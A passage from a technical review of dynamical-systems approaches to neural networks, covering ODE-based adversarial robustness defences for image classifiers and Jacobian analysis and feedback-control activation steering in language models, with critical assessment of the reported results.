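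SODEF makes the state of each clean training image an equilibrium of an ODE, so that altered versions flow back to it. Placing this ODE after the hidden layers of a network trained with TRADES reportedly raised accuracy under attack from 53.7% to 57.8% on CIFAR-10. Some of the evidence came from running AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on the original network and feeding the resulting images to SODEF. By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails. Because the original network was already robust, most of the images SODEF received in this test were clean.

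Croce and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images and kept the altered version of every image, including those that had not fooled the original network. Accuracy was 52.2% with SODEF and 53.9% without it. These attacks were designed for the original network, so a direct attack on SODEF could lower its accuracy further.

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that earlier methods imposed stability in the wrong regions. Some force all states toward a single equilibrium, which brings the classes closer together. SODEF attracts states to individual images, although reaching the region of the correct class would be enough. Others fix the regions before training has shown where the classes lie.

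Methods based on forward-invariant sets belong to this last group. A set is forward-invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside, and one can prove this by checking only the velocity at the edge. For $dx/dt = x - x^3$, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is forward-invariant because the velocity is 0.375 at the lower end and −1.875 at the upper end, so it points inward at both. The set stays invariant even if a disturbance changes the velocity by up to 0.375. Zhao and colleagues consider Lyapunov criteria and barrier certificates promising for certifiable learning. Barrier certificates are a related tool for proving that trajectories stay out of an unsafe region.

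Luo, Zou and Huang's own method, Zubov-Net, learns the regions together with the dynamics. Each class has an equilibrium and a function $W$ that is 0 there and increases toward 1 at the edge of the class's region. The values of these functions at the end state determine the prediction, so the classifier and the regions of attraction are supposed to match. To enforce the match, training penalises violations of Zubov's equation,

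$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\Phi\,(1 - W),$$

where $\Phi$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If a suitable $W$ satisfies this equation, the states with $W < 1$ are exactly the region of attraction. For $dx/dt = -x + x^3$, whose equilibrium at 0 attracts every state between −1 and 1, $W = x^2$ works with $\Phi = 2x^2$. A further penalty keeps the regions of different classes apart.

The network computes $W$ as $1 - e^{-V}$ from a function $V$ that is finite everywhere, so $W$ never reaches 1. If the edge of a class's region were where $W$ equals 1, every class's region would be the whole space, which is impossible with several classes. The algorithm that looks for the edges therefore has to search for a value of $W$ below 1.

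On four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, Luo, Zou and Huang report high accuracy on clean images and better results than competing methods under random noise and attacks. Some of the attacks were black-box, meaning they did not use the network's internal gradients, which partly answers the objection about masking. The researchers also prove that minimising the training losses guarantees a certified margin. But training evaluates the losses only at data and sampled points, and the equation might not hold between them.

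A margin around a state also has to be converted into a certified radius for an image. Zubov-Net puts an 18-layer residual network in front of the ODE, and the theory assumes only that this network has a finite Lipschitz constant. If the constant is $L$, a margin of $d$ at the start of the ODE certifies a radius of $d/L$ for the image. For the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network that Pauli and colleagues analysed, the proven bound on this constant was 1,273. With such a network in front of the ODE, a margin of 1 would certify a radius of only 0.0008.

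*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* also uses stable equilibria, in this case to make small alterations to an image decay before they can mislead a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The published gains for Zubov-Net, the contraction penalties and this detector come from their designers' own tests. The same was true of SODEF and closed-loop control until Croce and colleagues attacked them.

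## Has this approach helped to explain language models?

Most of the defences in the previous section protect image classifiers. With language models, researchers have mainly used dynamical tools to describe how the network processes text and to change the model's behaviour by altering its states.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, and every block then updates each vector twice. Leaving out the normalisation layers, the state $x_i$ of token $i$ changes as follows:

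$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = y_i + \mathrm{MLP}(y_i).$$

The attention update brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The second update comes from a small feedforward network (MLP) that processes each token separately. A text of 16 tokens therefore produces 16 trajectories through the same space, which influence one another only through attention. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final state, so many analysts follow only that token's trajectory.

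*Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that attention can amplify small changes, while normalisation limits the size of the states. Small differences between states can still grow within that limit. For example, two states of length 1 can start 0.01 apart and end up 2 apart.

### Sensitive blocks in a less sensitive network

Farid measured how training changes this sensitivity in two small models, Pythia-70M (6 blocks) and Pythia-160M (12 blocks), whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Farid treated the states of all the tokens in a 16-token text as one long vector, estimated the largest singular value of each block's Jacobian by power iteration, and averaged the results over eight prompts.

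The states themselves also grow from block to block, so Farid subtracts the logarithm of that growth. If a block stretches a change 6-fold but also doubles the length of the state, the relative stretching is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. All but the last row of this table are therefore logarithms, not factors:

| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative stretching, average block | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
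| Stretching by the whole network, per block | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

An average block of the 70M model went from stretching its worst direction about 2-fold to about 10-fold, relative to the growth of the state. The product of the blocks' separate stretching factors rose from about 2,400 to about 100 million, as the alignment ratios imply. The whole network's total stretching, without the correction for the state's growth, rose much less, from about 185-fold to about 750-fold.

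The blocks can become so much more sensitive than the network because each amplifies a different direction. Suppose each of six blocks doubles every change, except in one direction of its own, where it multiplies changes by 10. If one block multiplies a change by 10, the other five only double it, so the total is $10 \times 2^5 = 320$. The product of the blocks' norms is a million, and the alignment ratio is 0.42. If the blocks doubled changes in every direction, the total would be 64 and the ratio 1. The ratio can therefore fall just because each block amplifies its own direction more strongly, even if none of those directions changes.

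In both models, training lowered the alignment ratio well below its value in the untrained checkpoints. In the 70M model, the whole network's exponent settled within the first 3% of training, while the average block was still becoming more sensitive at the end.

Two small models, eight prompts and 16-token texts are a narrow basis for conclusions about models thousands of times larger that process much longer texts. Farid leaves open whether the pattern holds at scale and whether the alignment ratio predicts robustness.

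### Do aligned blocks make better models?

These measurements seem to contradict an earlier study, *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024). It found that blocks become more aligned during training and that better models have more closely aligned blocks.

They decomposed the Jacobian of each block's update, excluding the skip connection, as $J = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the input directions the block responds to, the columns of $U$ are the output directions it produces, and $S$ contains the singular values. If another block has the same directions, its matrices $U'$ and $V'$ also make $U'^\top J V'$ diagonal. The coupling score is 1 when the leading directions match exactly and falls as the match gets worse.

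Across more than 30 language models, average coupling accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, more than the number of parameters, depth or width did. Untrained models had no coupling between different blocks. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, coupling rose throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring blocks.

This is a correlation, and a better training recipe could raise both coupling and benchmark scores. Aubry and colleagues found an even stronger correlation in three small vision transformers, where coupling accounted for 93% of the variation in accuracy. But their data include several checkpoints from each training run, so any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

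The coupling score and the alignment ratio measure different things. The coupling score compares input directions with input directions and output directions with output directions, but stretching accumulates only if the *output* direction of one block matches the *input* direction of the next.

Suppose the updates of six blocks all respond to a single direction $v$ and write to a single direction $u$, with strength 3. The blocks are then perfectly coupled, whatever the angle between $u$ and $v$. If $u$ and $v$ are the same, each block multiplies a change in that direction by $1 + 3 = 4$, so the six together multiply it by 4,096, and the alignment ratio is 1. If they are perpendicular, each block writes to a direction that the next block's update doesn't respond to. The total stretching is only 18, although the product of the six norms is about 1,300, and the alignment ratio is 0.40. Coupling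 can therefore rise while the alignment ratio falls.

The two results would conflict if the leading input and output directions were also the same. Aubry and colleagues assume this when explaining why the lengths of states tend to grow exponentially with depth, and under this assumption the alignment ratio should be close to 1. Aubry and colleagues' scores also compare single-token Jacobians, whereas Farid used all 16 tokens together, and the Pythia models they followed through training are at least 40 times larger than Farid's. Computing both quantities on the same checkpoints would settle the question.

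Later work offers some support for the perpendicular picture. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed exact block Jacobians for three trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that training makes these Jacobians non-normal to a degree that varies with depth. A non-normal matrix has eigenvectors that are not perpendicular, so it can stretch a change far more than its eigenvalues suggest, as in the perpendicular example, where every eigenvalue is 1.

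Another of its findings is weaker evidence about the effects of training. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians came in complex pairs, which the paper interprets as rotation of the state. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers, matching Llama's width, would have almost 99% complex eigenvalues, so the percentage alone does not indicate that the model learned to rotate its states.

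### Do the tokens cluster?

Attention can pull tokens together. Farid describes a model by Geshkovski and colleagues in which each token is a point on a sphere and moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens. On a circle, where an angle $\psi_i$ gives the position of token $i$, the rule is

$$\frac{d\psi_i}{dt} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\cos(\psi_j-\psi_i)}\sin(\psi_j-\psi_i)}{\sum_j e^{\beta\cos(\psi_j-\psi_i)}}.$$

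The parameter $\beta$ controls how much extra weight a token gives to others that already point the same way. When $\beta = 0$, all tokens have equal weight and the equation becomes the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to explain how metronomes on a shared board synchronise. In this case, the tokens gather at one point.

With a large $\beta$, several clusters can survive for a long time. When two tokens are 90 degrees apart, the angle between them shrinks at 1 radian per unit of time if $\beta = 0$, but at only 0.013 if $\beta = 5$, because each token then attends almost entirely to itself. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that such clusters can last exponentially long before they merge, so a network of realistic depth may stop while they are still separate.

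Farid tested the prediction by running 20 prompts through GPT-2, an older language model with 12 blocks. The test scales every token's state to length 1 and takes the length of their average, which is 1 if all the tokens point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. When the model had random weights, this number rose from 0.19 to 0.80 through the network, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

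The idealised equation omits the learned attention matrices and the feedforward updates, any of which could keep tokens apart in a trained model. Farid suggests that they act like differences between the natural speeds of metronomes, which hinder synchronisation, but has not tested this.

Tokens can also differ substantially when the average is high. The states $(10, 5)$ and $(10, -5)$ score 0.89 because they share a large first component, yet they are 10 units apart. The clustering theory therefore describes attention with random weights better than it describes how a trained model processes text.

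### Bundles of trajectories

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the statistics of many trajectories together. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces, ran each piece through the 24 blocks of GPT-2 medium and recorded the last token's state after each block.

The trajectories formed a narrow bundle. At each block, the researchers found the directions in which the states varied most and discarded the rest. When they kept 256 of the 1,024 directions, the model's predictions differed from the originals by only about 10% as much as predictions for unrelated texts typically differ from each other. These directions turn gradually from block to block, so the bundle follows a curved surface, and no fixed set of 256 directions would be enough for all blocks.

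*Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* (2025) gives a much lower figure, reporting that tokens first spread out and then, in effective models, contract to surfaces of about 10 dimensions. The two figures need not conflict, because the lower one is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, while the higher one is the number of directions needed to contain the surface. For example, a long, winding curve is one-dimensional, since one number locates any point on it, but it can extend in hundreds of directions.

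Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict later states from earlier ones. They rotated and stretched the cloud of states at one layer to match the cloud at a later layer, then described the remaining errors as random noise. The errors were roughly normally distributed, and their variance grew by about 20% per block. A linear classifier trained to separate predicted states from real ones was right only 46% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

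The fit guarantees much of that agreement, because it forces the predicted cloud to have the same principal directions and spreads as the real one. The agreement therefore doesn't test whether the prediction for any particular text is right. The size of the errors is more informative, because it depended on the layer being predicted but not on the starting layer. A prediction from one block earlier was no better than one from ten blocks earlier. The equation describes the bundle but is little help in predicting where an individual text goes within it. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning lies in these individual deviations, which their equation treats as noise.

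The pattern depends on training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the errors were far from normally distributed and did not grow in the same way. Random token sequences also formed a bundle, but a linear classifier could separate it from the bundle for real text at every layer. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models behaved like the trained GPT-2, except that the final layer of the Mistral and Llama 3.2 models did not fit the equation.

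### Predicting what an intervention will do

A description of how a network's states change from layer to layer is more useful if it predicts how the output will respond when someone changes a state. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* did this for GPT-2-large with a 32-dimensional linear model. The paper changed only the last token's state and held the others fixed. Within one pass through the network, the others would not change anyway, because a token cannot influence the ones before it. But once GPT-2-large generates more text, later tokens depend on the altered states too. The linear model also applies to only one prompt, and the added vectors follow one chosen concept direction at each layer.

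If one linear model worked for many prompts, it would save a great deal of computation. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) tested whether one could by comparing 50 Jacobians of the same block, each computed from a different prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 reached about 0.8 in early and late blocks. It was lower in the middle blocks, where prompts about the same concept had a similarity of about 0.5.

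The similarity score compares only the directions that a block produces, not the directions to which it responds. If one Jacobian turns a change along $v$ into a change along $u$, and another turns a change perpendicular to $v$ into the same $u$ with equal strength, their similarity is 1, even though a change along $v$ has no effect under the second. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a Jacobian from one prompt will predict what a change does on another prompt.

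### Steering with feedback

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its states while it runs. To reduce toxic language, for example, researchers compute the model's average state at each layer for harmless prompts and for toxic ones. They then add a multiple of the difference to the model's state as it processes new text.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, interpret this kind of steering as proportional control, in which each correction is proportional to the current error. Such a controller can leave a permanent error. Suppose each correction removes half the error and each block then adds 0.1. The error settles at 0.2, where each correction removes 0.1 and the next block adds it back.

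Engineers fix this by adding a term that accumulates past errors and another that reacts to how fast the error is changing. With $e_k$ as the average difference at layer $k$, the steering vector of this PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is

$$K_p e_k + K_i\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{k-1}) + K_d\,(e_k - e_{k-1}).$$

The second term keeps growing until the lasting error disappears, and the third reduces overshooting.

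Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies. The share of replies that a classifier judged toxic fell from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama3-8B. Simple mean-difference steering, without the extra terms, achieved most of this reduction, reaching 0.68% in Gemma and 1.21% in Llama when each layer's vector accounted for the earlier corrections. In Gemma, the further gain from the extra terms is smaller than the variation between runs.

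The stability proof is also hard to apply. It requires $M|1-K_p| + MK_i < 1$, where $M$ is the largest factor by which any block's average Jacobian stretches a vector. Farid's figures imply a factor of about 20 for a typical block of the trained Pythia-70M. With $M = 20$, $K_i$ would have to be below 0.05 and $K_p$ within 0.05 of 1, so each layer would have to remove nearly all of the error at once. Averaging over prompts may make $M$ smaller, but no one can rely on the proof until someone measures $M$.

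This controller also computes its vectors in advance from average errors, so it does not react to the text that the model is processing. Skifstad and colleagues therefore call it open-loop. Their own controller measures the current state $z_k$ at every layer and compares its component along a concept direction $v_k$ with a target $\beta_k^*$. The correction is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

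The matrix $K_k$ comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that balances the remaining error against the size of the corrections. The method uses the Jacobians of the later blocks to estimate how those blocks will change each correction. For example, if the later blocks double a change three times, a correction of 1 before them has the same effect as a correction of 8 after them.

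The vector $K_kv_k$ can be computed once and stored, so during inference the method is ordinary steering along an adjusted direction, with a strength that depends on the current text. This takes only a few vector operations per layer, whereas the image defence based on closed-loop control made inference 59 times slower when Croce and colleagues retested it.

Skifstad and colleagues also tested a PID controller, which reacts to the current state but does not use Jacobians. Comparing the two controllers shows how much it helps to know the layer dynamics. The results below give the percentage of toxic replies, with perplexity as a check on fluency. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better.

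| Model | No steering | PID, computed in advance | Feedback without Jacobians | Feedback with Jacobians | Perplexity without steering | Perplexity with Jacobian feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 8.95 | 12.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6.74 | 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | – | 0.28 | 0.22 | 8.61 | 8.83 |

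Jacobian feedback gave the lowest toxicity in every model, but on the largest one it produced only about 3 fewer toxic replies per 5,000 than simple feedback. The PID method of Nguyen and colleagues did not reduce toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. The plain mean-difference method it builds on failed there too, so the extra terms may not be the cause. For each method, the table shows results for the setting that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity acceptable. This makes all the steering methods look somewhat better than they would with settings fixed beforehand.

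The second test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by refusing to answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, measures whether steering damages other abilities.

| Model | TruthfulQA, no steering | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians | MMLU, no steering | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians |
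|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 75.4 |

The gains on TruthfulQA are large, but the two biggest models lost about 7 points on MMLU. On Qwen-2.5-14B, ODESteer, a competing method based on differential equations, reached 71.6 on TruthfulQA and kept 78.1 on MMLU, a combination many users would prefer. I exclude the paper's other PID results for truthfulness from the comparison because they are identical to two decimals for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which suggests a copying error.

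The controller also has a bound on how far the state can drift from its target. The bound depends on the curvature of each block's response, which Skifstad and colleagues estimated from sample runs. The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but the drift could exceed it if a text produces stronger curvature than the samples did.

### Finding parts that people can read

Steering depends on knowing which direction stands for toxicity or truthfulness. Both controllers derive that direction from prompts that people have sorted into two groups. The Jacobians describe how a change along the direction will spread, but not what the direction means.

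Some researchers try to interpret the linearised network itself. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes the nonlinear factors at the values they take for one text. For that text, the whole model then becomes an almost exactly linear map, whose singular vectors can be translated into words, layer by layer. Like the pointwise affine form in an earlier section, the map reproduces the output for one input but doesn't describe how the output changes when the input does. If we write $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and freeze the first factor at 3, we get $3x$, which has the correct value of 9 at $x = 3$ but a slope of 3 instead of 6.

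Gurnee and colleagues (2026) average the Jacobians from a middle layer to the output over many texts, which gives a more general result than the Jacobian for a single text. They use this average, called the Jacobian lens, to read the middle layer's states as words, and claim that it reveals an internal "workspace" in language models. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that the singular values and directions of an average can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve every length, but their average is zero. A direction that strongly affects the output on every text, but in opposite ways on different texts, could therefore be invisible through the lens.

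Feature-based interpretability instead looks for neurons or directions that respond to a recognisable concept, then tests the effect of changing them. The toxicity tests by Nguyen and colleagues include one such method, AURA, which weakens individual neurons that respond to toxic text. AURA left 2.12% of replies toxic in Gemma2-2B and 1.90% in Llama3-8B, compared with 0.51% and 0.72% for PID steering. But AURA caused no measurable drop in MMLU scores, while PID steering lowered them by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. Neither steering paper compares its controller with sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.
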